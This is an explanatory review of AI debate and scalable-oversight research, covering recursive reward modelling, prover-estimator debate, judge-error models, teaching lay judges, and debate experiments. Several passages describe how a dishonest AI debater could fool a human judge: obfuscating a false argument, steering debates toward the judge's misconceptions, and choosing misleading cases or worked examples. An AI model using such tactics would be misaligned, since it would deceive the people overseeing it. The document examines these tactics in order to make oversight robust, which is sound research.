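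Irving and colleagues' best-known example avoids this difficulty. In their single-pixel debate, two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and one player argues for the wrong animal. Both may say anything and draw rectangles on a blank background, but each can reveal only one pixel. If A says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, B might say that the green is a blade of grass. A replies that grass would also be green above or below the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about the colour of one pixel, which A can reveal. Irving and colleagues played this informally and found that the honest player usually won.

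They also ran an experiment with programs as players and a neural network as the judge. The judge had learned to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing pixels, three each. With this debate, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, its accuracy fell to 74.4%. Many of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only pixels that had ink on them, so the honest player could not disprove an 8 by pointing to a gap in it.

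In both games the judge has only an information gap. A person who has never seen the photograph still knows what cats and grass look like, and the neural network had been trained on digits. The results show that a few well-chosen facts can be enough for a judge who already has the right concepts.

### Recursive reward modelling

Debate follows one disputed point, whereas recursive reward modelling helps the judge with every part of the evaluation. Leike and colleagues imagine training an agent to write fantasy novels. The judge would have to read a whole novel to give feedback on it, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. The judge can train these assistants with ordinary feedback because most educated people could do the smaller tasks themselves. For an agent that writes research papers, an assistant would check whether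 the experiments were done correctly and reported accurately.

The arrangement has been compared to a company in which each manager evaluates only their direct reports, with help from other teams. As the chain of agents gets longer, the judge does less of the evaluation and trusts the assistants with more of the details. The argument for safety resembles a proof by induction. If the first agent does what the user intends, and each agent helps to train another that does so too, then all of them do. The argument holds only if small mistakes don't grow along the chain.

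Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a version of this on whole novels. They cut each book into passages, trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise a passage, then had it summarise the summaries until one remained. At each level, people wrote example summaries or chose the better of two. They could do this quickly without having read the books. Wu and colleagues estimate that feedback from people who had to read each book first would have cost more than 50 times as much.

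The final summaries were sensible, but matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of the books. They often left out important details or missed the broader context. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the best-rated summary from a model trained only to imitate people mentioned a woman called Laura who had breast cancer, but not that Obama won the election. Someone who sees only the summaries one level down can't restore what those summaries omit.

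Wu and colleagues also noticed that further training on the lowest level generally improved the summaries one level up, though they didn't measure this systematically. If improvements spread upwards, mistakes probably do too. The experiment is weaker evidence about knowledge gaps, because people who judge summaries of novels are limited more by time than by missing concepts.

An assistant can also point out flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people looked for problems in answers with or without criticisms written by a model. With the criticisms, they found more problems of every kind in about the same time and rated the answers lower. They edited only 15.3% of the model's criticisms that they used. Reports of minor problems and omissions increased most, while complaints about accuracy rose only modestly. The model had learned from criticisms by the same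 group of people, so it mainly helped them to be more careful. It probably couldn't have pointed out problems that none of them would have understood.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 project in which one model criticises a mathematical proof and another criticises the criticism. This resembles the scheme that Leike and colleagues proposed. It is easier to apply to proofs than to most questions because mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid.

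### Combining the assistants' reports

Even if every assistant is right, the judge has to work out what their reports mean together. In the surgical case, suppose one assistant reports that the file records no X-ray, another that the guidelines recommend an X-ray when the anatomy is unclear, and a third that the court decisions in the opinion are genuine. To reach a verdict, the judge has to know whether ignoring a recommendation counts as negligence, and whether hospitals always record their X-rays.

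Mathematical work on debate usually assumes that this problem doesn't arise. Li and colleagues use an "aggregator", a rule that turns the answers to the smaller questions into an answer to the larger one, such as "a claim is true if most published papers support it". They assume that the rule is simple, that everybody agrees on it at the start, and that people can easily verify that the smaller questions fit it. In the surgical case, a layperson who doesn't know that a negligence claim requires causation could not verify that the smaller questions fit the rule.

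The debaters could also argue about the rule. B might object that A has left out causation, and prove it by quoting a legal textbook's list of what a patient has to show. This would work well in law, where people write such rules down, but less well for weighing a patient's age against the severity of inflammation, which a surgeon may do from experience without being able to state a rule. Irving and colleagues raise the same concern. They think debate can handle evidence that combines by simple addition, but are unsure whether it gives the right result in general.

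### Obfuscated arguments

So far, B has always been able to find A's mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, examine what happens when B cannot. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so hard that neither debater knows which part is false. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem and credit Barnes with describing it in 2020 after it arose naturally in experiments.

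They illustrate it with another question about primes. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A quick test can show that x is not prime without finding its factors. A claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals, and says that none contains a factor. B knows from the test that one of these claims must be false. To find out which, B would have to factor x, and nobody knows a fast way to do this for very large numbers. B could win the debate about 667 only because 667 is easy to factor.

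The judge hears A defend each step and B insist that there is a mistake somewhere. If the judge checks a few steps, those steps will probably be correct. The debate would look the same to the judge if A's long argument were sound and B's claim were false. An expert judge might know about the quick test and ignore A's argument, but a layperson might not, so the judge's knowledge matters again in exactly the cases that the protocol was supposed to handle.

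The protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by not dividing the question. The debater arguing for the correct answer can expect to do better than a liar, even with limited computing time. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the debaters must write out the entire argument in terms that people can judge. For a large piece of software, they would have to explain how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

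### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own solution doesn't require B to find the flaw. A, the prover, divides a claim into sub-claims. B, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. A then picks a sub-claim and says whether B's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat this with that sub-claim. A human judges the last claim. In each round, A receives a reward in proportion to B's error, but only if A got the direction of the error right.

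Suppose A makes ten sub-claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. B can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever A picks is probably true, in which case B's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If A does the same thing in the next round, B's error shrinks to about one point. A therefore gains very little from hiding the mistake.

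Unfortunately, B could give the same answer to an honest argument. If all ten sub-claims are true, and the conclusion requires all of them, B can still say that one is probably false. An honest A can point out that B's probabilities are too low, but again only by ten points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability δ of being wrong:

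probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × δ

An argument that requires all ten of its sub-claims has ρ = 10. A claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do, has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. To reject this claim, B must be wrong by about 25 points on a typical favourable study, and A can win by pointing this out. The rewards also grow each round, so an honest A can make up for earlier losses when the human judges the last claim.

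The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety. They prove that an honest B can win on average against false arguments with computing effort comparable to A's. But that effort includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each step. The factor is 512 for three sub-claims and more than a billion for ten, so A has to divide each claim into only a few sub-claims. They have also corrected an error in the main theorem that came from how an earlier version of the paper defined stability.

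### Testing for fragile arguments

Li and colleagues later simplified the protocol. A again divides a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. B either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to a few of them, in which case A loses, or picks one at random to examine further.

Suppose A says that 66 of the 99 papers on a question support a claim. If most papers do not in fact support it, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so picking one of the 66 at random finds a wrong one at least 26% of the time. If each paper depends on 99 pieces of evidence in the same way, there are 9,801 leaf claims, but a single debate still catches a false conclusion at least one time in 16. Repeating the debate 47 times would catch it with about 95% probability. If A had said that only 50 of the 99 papers supported the claim, B could win without reading any of them by pointing out that one wrong paper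 would overturn it.

In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every individual question. In prover-estimator debate, B's winning strategy may depend on A's in a complicated way, and the guarantee holds only on average. A false claim about surgery could therefore survive if B did well enough on other questions.

Halving saves the judge work only when B can tell which half contains the error, and the 1,024-step argument depended on this. Both halves must be correct for the whole to be correct, so ρ is 2 in every round. If B picks a half at random each time, B has only a 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of reaching the faulty step, which is no better than picking one of the 1,024 steps at random at the start.

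Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, so the debaters can ask a person for an answer but cannot inspect how the person reached it. Any such protocol with d rounds needs on the order of ρᵈ questions.

They defend the restriction by saying that we should distrust an argument that depends on every one of many imprecise human judgments. This seems right for a claim about what most research shows. The restriction is a bigger loss in fields where correct arguments are long chains, such as mathematics, or for a diagnosis that one test result decides. It matters less for a short argument. The surgical case has two questions, whether the surgeon was careless and whether this caused the harm, so ρ = 2, and two random choices in a row still have a fair chance of finding a mistake.

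### When the judge is wrong

A protocol may divide an argument perfectly and still fail because the judge gets the leaf claims wrong. In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Irving suggests allowing for such errors by treating the judge as a function H that answers questions from a distribution μ. He assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ, but nobody has to know which ones.

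To protect against these errors, he adds a rule called "Bob rejection", after the usual name for the debater who attacks a claim. B may choose a set of questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any others, as long as the set makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. If there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, B can replace up to 100 answers. With perfect debaters, A can win only with an argument that survives any such replacement. Since the questions the judge actually gets wrong are among the sets B could have chosen, the judge's mistakes can't make a false argument win.

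It is difficult to say which questions μ should contain. They could be the questions people normally receive (the natural distribution) or the questions trained debaters bring to the judge (the induced distribution). Suppose laypeople answer 99% of ordinary medical questions correctly, but are always wrong about whether signing a consent form prevents a patient from suing. A dishonest debater who discovers this will steer every debate towards consent forms. The judge will then be wrong on close to 100% of the questions that decide debates, even though the error rate on natural questions is still 1%.

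Researchers can at least observe the induced distribution by recording what trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer those questions well. Measuring ε is also hard, because researchers often have no reliable answers to compare with the judge's. One suggestion in the discussion of the post is to have larger and more expert teams spend longer on a sample of questions. Another is to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then reduce it slightly, but this would set ε based on the system's usefulness rather than its safety.

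A reader of the post raised a further objection, using the question of whether a computer program ever stops running. The answers relevant to any one program are a tiny fraction of all answers about programs, so B might be able to replace all of them. The surgical case has the same problem. If μ covers medicine in general, questions about bile ducts may make up less than 1% of it, and an honest A could never win. A narrower μ would solve this, but then researchers would need to know how often laypeople are wrong about bile ducts in particular.

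Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, go further and remove the second debater, B. They object that debate needs two equally capable systems and a reason for one of them to tell the truth. They show that a single AI system can prove its answer to a weak judge if the answer would stay the same when a small fraction, ε, of the human judgments behind it were wrong. In one of their protocols, the number of judgments the judge must check grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. If errors in 1% of the judgments would not change the answer, the judge needs some multiple of 100 checks, however many judgments the answer rests on. This could let a person check a long legal contract without reading every passage.

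Chen and colleagues suggest making answers more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people. Both reduce careless mistakes but do little to correct misconceptions that most laypeople share.

### Can the debaters learn what is true?

The theory above mostly assumes that the debaters already know how the judge will decide. In practice, they have to learn this from the judge's verdicts during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models this process. In each round, one debater proposes an answer, both give arguments, and the judge says which answer the debate supports. The debaters never see the true answer. The paper counts how often the proposed answers are wrong.

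They find that an opponent can make learning harder. On some problems, two cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes, while two opposing debaters never learn. A few wrong verdicts can also lead to many more mistakes. For any number d greater than 1, there is a problem that the best non-random learner can master with d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge is wrong in k rounds, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees the true answers apart from k errors, the number of mistakes can stay close to k when k is large. These are worst cases, and typical questions may be easier, but they are a reason to care about a judge's accuracy even when wrong verdicts are rare.

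Lechner and colleagues also question whether an AI system's advantage over a judge is computing power. They think it more likely comes from facts about the world that the system has learned and people have not. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In general this computation looks impossibly hard, and AlphaFold probably succeeds because it has learned what the proteins found in nature are like.

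The complexity argument rests on the assumption that the judge could check any step but has no time to check them all, which matters when the judge has a knowledge gap. A system trained on 100,000 recorded operations might recognise that a surgeon was about to cut the wrong duct without being able to explain why in a series of steps. It could offer its record of past predictions as evidence, but the judge would then need to know how far to trust a record from other patients in a case like this one.

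## The view that the protocol can teach the judge

A judge who lacks the concepts in an argument may learn them during the protocol. If A's case depends on causation, someone can explain causation to the judge before the debate reaches it. The relevant limit is then how much the judge knows when giving the verdict, which may be much more than the judge knew at the start.

A protocol could plausibly teach the judge enough, because a single question requires only a small part of a field. Surgeons train for years to treat whatever patient comes next, whereas the judge in the malpractice case has to understand only one operation and a few legal rules. An AI system can also teach the judge one-on-one and answer as many questions as the judge asks. Simonsmeier and colleagues pooled nine randomised trials and found that people who received relevant knowledge before a lesson scored higher at the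 end of it.

### How much a judge has to hold in mind

Sweller and colleagues' claims about working memory are part of cognitive load theory, according to which some material is hard to learn because of the load it puts on working memory. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself, and extraneous load comes from how it is presented, for example with a diagram and its labels on different pages.

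Intrinsic load depends on element interactivity, the number of parts a learner has to hold in mind at once because each makes sense only in relation to the others. A list of fifty foreign words is long but has low element interactivity, because a learner can memorise one word at a time. A short equation can be harder to understand because the learner has to see how all its symbols relate.

Suppose B argues that an X-ray would not have saved the patient's bile duct. To take this kind of X-ray, surgeons inject dye through a small cut in the duct, so a surgeon who had picked the wrong duct would have cut it anyway. A replies that the X-ray would have revealed the mistake while it was still easy to repair. To follow this reply, a layperson has to put six things together:

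1. The surgeon injects dye so that the ducts show up on the X-ray.
2. This requires a small cut in the duct that the surgeon believes is the gallbladder's.
3. If the surgeon has the wrong duct, the small cut is in the main bile duct.
4. The X-ray then shows the mistake before the surgeon cuts right through the duct.
5. A small cut is much easier to repair than a severed duct.
6. The patient has to show that the surgeon's lapse caused the harm.

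A surgeon knows the first five elements as one procedure, so the surgeon has to relate only two elements, the procedure and the legal rule. If working memory holds three to five items, as Cowan estimates, the surgeon can easily hold A's reply in mind but the layperson can't. Someone else might divide the argument into five elements or eight, but the surgeon would still have fewer to handle than the layperson.

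A teacher could help by explaining the X-ray procedure on its own, with a labelled drawing, before A uses it in an argument. If the judge comes to think of it as one procedure, A's reply becomes almost as simple for the judge as for the surgeon. But a judge who has just heard five facts may still have to remember them separately. *Improving Instructional Explanations in Netbased Communication Between Experts and Laypersons* (Wittwer, 2005) describes how medical students first reason in chains of small steps, which merge into larger units they can recall whole only after practice with patients. A briefed judge will usually be somewhere between the layperson and the surgeon.

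### Worked examples and expertise reversal

Judges can build a schema faster by studying worked examples, which are problems with full solutions. Novices who try to solve a problem alone use much of their working memory searching for something that works. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that a detailed solution removes this search, leaving room to build the missing schema. Before the surgical debate, a judge could study a case already decided in court, with each step from the hospital file to the verdict written out.

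The Chartered College also describes a 2010 experiment by Oksa and colleagues that resembles a debate judge's work more closely than an algebra lesson does. Novices read extracts from a Shakespeare play. Those who had a modern English translation and an interpretation beside each line learned more than those who had only the original text. An AI assistant could annotate a debater's statements similarly. For Shakespeare experts, however, the original text alone worked better.

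This is an example of expertise reversal. In 2025, Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod published a meta-analysis of the effect, with 176 effect sizes from 60 studies and almost 6,000 participants. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports that novices learned more with high support than with low support (d = 0.505), while knowledgeable learners learned less (d = −0.428), where d is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with high support would score higher than about 69% of novices with low support. The average knowledgeable learner with high support would score higher than only about 33% of knowledgeable learners with low support.

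According to the blog post *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, guidance that experts don't need can make them do worse because they still have to read it and fit it to what they already know, which uses up working memory. Learning & the Brain adds that support may make novices feel more competent but experts less free, so motivation could also be part of the explanation.

The same explanation therefore won't suit every judge. An explanation of the bile ducts that helps a layperson might distract a nurse from the argument. The effect was smaller in languages and the humanities, though, and a malpractice debate is more like those subjects than like physics. Learning & the Brain points out that prior knowledge and support both vary by degree, so a teacher can't use the two averages to work out how much to explain to someone with intermediate knowledge.

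### Comparing cases before hearing the principle

Defining the key terms first may not be enough to prepare a judge, because a novice can know a definition and still miss what it refers to. Schwartz and Bransford (1998), in *A Time for Telling*, give the example of a sentence about a dressmaker who cuts cloth with scissors. Anyone can understand it, but someone who knows scissors well pictures heavy shears with off-centre blades, one of which rests on the table to keep the cut steady. That reader would notice if the dressmaker had picked up a barber's pair.

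Schwartz and Bransford argue that people learn such distinctions by comparing cases, and that an explanation works best afterwards. They cite an experiment in which adults learned the names of letters in an unfamiliar alphabet. People who first spent ten minutes comparing the letters learned the names faster than people who had never seen them. Copying the letters for twelve minutes didn't give this advantage. So even names may be easier to learn once the learner can tell the named things apart. A lay judge might likewise remember more easily which duct is which after comparing a few drawings of them.

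In their own first experiment, 21 undergraduates completed a lesson about memory. Each student looked for patterns to graph in simplified data from one group of classic experiments, and read a description of the patterns from a second group. Everyone then heard the same lecture about both groups of experiments. A week later, the students predicted the results of a new experiment, in which some people would read a passage about washing clothes with its title and others would read it without the title. They also marked eight statements about memory as true or false.

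The students marked 93% of the statements correctly on average, and did well whether or not they had analysed the relevant data. But they based their predictions mainly on the concepts whose data they had analysed themselves. Their scores on the statements did not predict how well they used the same concepts in the new experiment.

This matters when checking whether a judge has learned enough, because deciding a debate is more like predicting the new experiment than like marking statements true or false. The judge has to notice which concept applies. A judge might correctly mark as true the statement that negligence requires causation, and then not notice that A's argument leaves causation out.

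Schwartz and Bransford tested whether the students had just worked harder on the data than on the descriptions. They asked 18 graduate students to analyse the data on one topic and then read a chapter about it. On the other topic, the students read the chapter and wrote a two- to three-page summary. Both assignments took about an hour and a half to two hours on average, but the students again made more correct predictions on the topic whose data they had analysed.

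The students' homework suggests why. Students used a concept in their predictions only 11% of the time when they had overlooked it in their summary, but 44% of the time when they had overlooked the corresponding pattern in the data. Comparing cases seems to have helped them learn things from the chapter that they had not discovered for themselves. They still needed the explanation, however. In a third experiment, students who analysed the cases twice without hearing a lecture made less accurate predictions than those who analysed them once and then heard one.

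Schwartz later found something similar in physics with 128 adolescents. Some learned concepts and formulas, such as the one for density, and then practised on a set of cases. Others had to invent formulas for the same cases before anyone explained them. Both groups became equally good at using the formulas, but Schwartz concludes that hearing the concepts first can make students less likely to learn the underlying structure. Similarly, a judge who has learned a definition of negligence could apply it to a textbook case but fail to recognise negligence in a hospital file.

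The first two experiments on memory were small and took far more time than a protocol could usually allow. The graduate students spent longer preparing for a few concepts than most people would spend reading a debate. Roelle and Berthold, in *Effects of Comparing Contrasting Cases and Inventing on Learning*, add that when cases are complex, learners may need more help than an instruction to compare them. Hospital files are complex, so someone would have to simplify them first, and so decide which details the judge sees.

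### Why explanations often fail

An expert who explains something has to guess what the other person already knows. Wittwer recounts a 1999 study by Pamela Hinds in which mobile phone specialists predicted how long novices would take to do a complicated, unfamiliar task on a phone. The specialists consistently underestimated how long the novices would need. Hinds called this the curse of expertise. Experts have simplified the task in their minds and no longer remember how slow they once were.

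Medical students have remarked that after six months of training they were already forgetting what laypeople know about medicine. Experts sometimes make the opposite mistake and underestimate what laypeople know. In another study that Wittwer describes, computer experts did this when estimating how many laypeople knew common technical terms.

Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, measured how the problem develops within a single session. In each of three rounds, 131 students answered the same 40 trivia questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated what percentage of other people would know each answer without studying it. By the third round, the students' own scores had risen from 43% to 88%, and their overestimate of other people's knowledge had grown from 9 to 12 percentage points. The correlation between their estimates and the real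 difficulty of the questions fell from 0.55 to 0.49. These changes in their estimates are small, but the students had only just learned the answers.

Trying harder may not prevent this mistake. Tullis and Feder cite earlier studies in which people still made it after being warned about it, or when they had a financial reason to avoid it. They think that people can tell a question is hard when they struggle to answer it, and that they lose this clue once they learn the answers, because every question then feels easy. When Tullis and Feder got people to rely less on their own knowledge, the estimates didn't improve, because people had nothing better to rely on. An AI system may make different mistakes about a judge than a person would, but it too will need some information about the judge.

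Experts often don't look for this information. Wittwer cites a study of computer advisers who rarely asked what their clients knew or checked whether the clients had understood. Jucks, Brummernhenrich and colleagues write in *Diagnosis and repair* that online advisers generally don't notice how a layperson's understanding differs from the correct one. When they do notice, they may just give the correct information without explaining what is wrong with the layperson's idea.

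An experiment in *Are instructional explanations more effective in the context of an impasse?* (2008) shows why the second problem matters. Learners who saw how their own idea conflicted with the text before reading an explanation remembered more, solved more new problems and kept fewer flawed ideas than learners who read only the explanation. If the lay judge assumes that a consent form protects the surgeon, a correct account of negligence may not correct that assumption unless it mentions the form.

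### Telling experts what a layperson knows

Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2004), in *Can Experts Benefit from Information about a Layperson’s Knowledge*, tested whether people explain things better when they know more about the person they are talking to. They studied 60 pairs of students. Each pair had an advanced computer science student and a layperson who studied psychology or another subject in the humanities. The two sat in different rooms and wrote to each other. The layperson sent six prepared questions, such as why a printer prints only one part of a web page, and could ask any number of follow-up questions.

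In a third of the pairs, the expert could see how well the layperson had done on tests of computer and internet knowledge, and how well they understood two technical terms relevant to each question. In another third, the expert saw no results. In the rest, the expert saw results drawn at random from those of earlier participants. The laypeople wrote answers to the six questions before and after the conversation, and two raters marked the answers from 0 to 3.

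| What the expert saw | Average mark before | Average mark after | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layperson's own results | 0.46 | 1.97 | 2.15 |
| Nothing | 0.68 | 1.66 | 4.35 |
| Random results | 0.58 | 1.37 | 4.70 |

This is good evidence that people can learn missing concepts on the spot. Laypeople learned a fair amount from experts who had no information about them, and when the experts had correct information, laypeople learned more and asked half as many follow-up questions. The correct results seem to have done more than remind the experts that they were writing to a layperson, because random results would have been just as good a reminder, and laypeople in that group learned the least. We can't conclude that wrong information is worse than none, because the main statistical test compared correct results with random ones, and the difference between the groups with random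 results and no results is small.

An earlier study by Nückles and Stürz found a similar benefit when laypeople just rated their own computer knowledge. A protocol might therefore be able to use a few self-rating questions instead of a long test, if judges in other fields can rate themselves about as well.

In a second experiment, Wittwer tested the effects of overestimating and underestimating a layperson's knowledge. All 45 laypeople had moderately low knowledge of computers. The experts saw a knowledge level that was correct, two points too high, or two points too low on a six-point scale. When the experts saw the correct level, the laypeople gained 8.47 points out of 18, compared with 6.23 when the level was too high and 6.37 when it was too low.

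Experts who overestimated a layperson's knowledge used about 20 technical terms on average, compared with 11 for those who underestimated it. The overestimated laypeople asked the most questions about what the expert meant. The underestimated ones asked few such questions, and seem to have understood the simpler explanations without learning enough from them. So making everything as simple as possible isn't a safe strategy for a debater.

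The laypeople's questions did not make up for the experts' mistakes either. Laypeople whom the experts had misjudged asked at least twice as many questions as the others and still learned less. This is a concern for consultancy, where the judge's questions are the main protection against a bad explanation.

### Learning from flawed arguments

The laypeople in these experiments read explanations from people who were trying to be correct. A debate judge also reads bad arguments. If A is wrong, the judge might learn from seeing where A's argument fails, just as students can learn from other people's mistakes.

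*A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers. The papers compared studying erroneous examples, which are solutions containing a mistake, with studying correct examples or solving problems. Erroneous examples helped slightly more (g = 0.136, where g is a measure much like d). If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner who studied erroneous examples would score higher than about 55% of those who did not, compared with 50% if the examples made no difference.

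The benefit was larger when learners received an explanation of the error, or a prompt to explain it themselves. Debate seems to provide such explanations, since B's job is to show what is wrong with A's argument. But B, unlike a teacher explaining a known error, may be attacking a correct step, and the judge might then learn a false rule. Asking the judge to explain the supposed error wouldn't prevent this, because people can also come up with reasons to think a correct step is wrong. The small average benefit may therefore disappear in a debate, or turn into harm.

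### Teachers with a stake in the verdict

The main objection to relying on any of this research is that the teachers were honest and had no stake in what the learners concluded. In Wittwer's experiments, the experts received 12 euros and were told to answer each question as well as possible. Their pay did not depend on what the layperson came to believe. But a debater is rewarded for winning, so it will teach the judge only as much as helps it win.

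A dishonest debater could also use each of the methods above. Schwartz and Bransford chose their cases to make the important differences visible. A debater defending the surgeon could instead choose several operations in which the surgeon took no X-ray and nothing went wrong. The judge would compare them carefully and conclude that X-rays are optional. The debater could also use a worked example to teach the judge a correct rule from a case that differs from the present one in a way the judge won't notice.

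Giving debaters information about the judge is riskier still. If the judge doesn't know about causation, an honest expert who sees this can explain it, but a dishonest debater can make an argument that relies on the judge's ignorance. The experiment on news headlines showed that people may believe false explanations more readily than true ones, even when the explanations aren't written for a particular reader.

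Someone with no stake in the verdict could teach the judge before the debate starts. However, it may be hard to explain negligence or the X-ray procedure without favouring one side if the debaters disagree about them. An opponent could also point out a misleading lesson, but would have to use terms that the judge has only just learned and may have misunderstood.

### How much a short lesson can supply

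Even honest teachers with accurate information about the learner supplied only part of the knowledge the learner lacked. In the experiment with 60 pairs, the best-taught group averaged 1.97 at the end, where 2 meant a roughly correct answer and 3 a completely correct one. In the second experiment, the laypeople started with about 1 point out of 18, and the best-taught group finished with roughly half the points.

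The sessions lasted about two and a half hours, including the tests. The final test also repeated the questions the expert had just answered, so it measured what people could learn about a question from an explanation of its answer. They would probably have done worse on new questions. In Buchin and Mulligan's experiment, three days of studying related topics did not help people learn a new topic in the same field.

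In a few hours, a lay judge could probably learn how surgeons X-ray the bile ducts and why a patient has to show causation, but could not learn to recognise dangerous inflammation in a photograph. If the threshold O'Reilly and colleagues found in their ecology study reflects a real effect of knowledge, a few new facts might not help someone who starts far below it. A short lesson is most likely to work when the judge already knows most of what an argument requires and lacks one or two concepts that somebody can identify beforehand.

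## Does an opponent help a judge who lacks knowledge?

Even after a good lesson, a lay judge will often lack knowledge that an argument requires. An opponent might help by pointing to one step the judge can check, or might only add a second argument that the judge can't follow. Debate has worked better in experiments that hide a text from the judge than in those where the judge sees everything but understands less of it than the debaters do.

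### When the judge cannot read the text

The first attempt to use opposing arguments to help judges who lack knowledge failed. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right or wrong answers to questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. Some had only the passage, some also had the quotations, and some had the passage, quotations and arguments. The workers did best with the passage and quotations, and adding the arguments brought no clear further benefit.

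Parrish and colleagues suggest that the arguments may have failed to help judges because the writers worked separately, so neither responded to the other's argument. But in a follow-up study, two turns of debate didn't significantly help judges either.

Michael and colleagues gave everyone more time. Their 19 participants, including 12 students from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters could reply to each other over several rounds, and each could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but lost points for every extra round. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies.

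The mistakes in debate and consultancy had different causes. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after a debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after a consultancy, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate to become more accurate, and consultancy less accurate, as debaters become more skilled. But when they replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, they found no difference between the two protocols.

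*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) did find that an opponent helped, using AI debaters optimised to be persuasive. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%.

Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage. This suggests that some of the advantage came from finding evidence rather than from judging it better.

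### When the judge sees everything

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared the two situations directly, using AI models as both debaters and judges. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and gave the judge two possible answers to each question. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, two weaker models (Gemini Pro 1.0 and GPT-3.5) and a much weaker one, Gemma 7B. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the questions with images.

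| Type of question | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| About a text hidden from the judge | Better | Better, except for the weakest judge |
| Mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge, with nothing hidden | Better | Mixed |
| Text and images, with nothing hidden | Better | No clear difference |

When nothing was hidden from the judge, the benefit of debate depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 did better with a debate than alone, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear change, and Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debaters, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was as able as the debaters, which were copies of it. If so, debate would help only judges of intermediate ability. The evidence for this is weak, because the gain for GPT-3.5 was only just statistically significant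 (p = 0.037) and was one of many comparisons.

Consultancy is also easy to beat, since the experimenters made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the AI system argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. A lone consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When the AI system faced an opponent, the judge rejected its wrong answers much more often, but also rejected more of its right ones.

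Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving a verdict made no difference or made things worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges relied on their own reasoning and disregarded the debaters' better reasoning. If so, some judges might do better by deferring to the debaters' reasoning than by checking it badly.

### Non-programmers judging code

A team at New York University tried to test judges with a real knowledge gap. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which five people who had never programmed judged questions about code. Each question showed a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and the judge had to decide which output was correct. One function started with the values 0, 0 and 1, then produced each new value by adding the previous three. The judge had to say whether f(8) was 21 or 24.

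The first pilot used GPT-4 Turbo as the debaters and consultants. Judges were right in eight of ten debates and all ten consultancies. The second pilot used Claude 3 Opus and harder questions. Judges were right in eight of ten debates and nine of ten consultancies.

The team concluded that the experiment hadn't worked, so these scores don't show that laypeople can judge code without an opponent. They wanted to imitate a future AI system that could exploit a judge's ignorance, and used consultancy to test whether the models could do this. A judge who always believes a consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time will be right about 50% of the time. A score of 100% means that the dishonest consultants never fooled anyone, so an opponent had no mistakes to correct.

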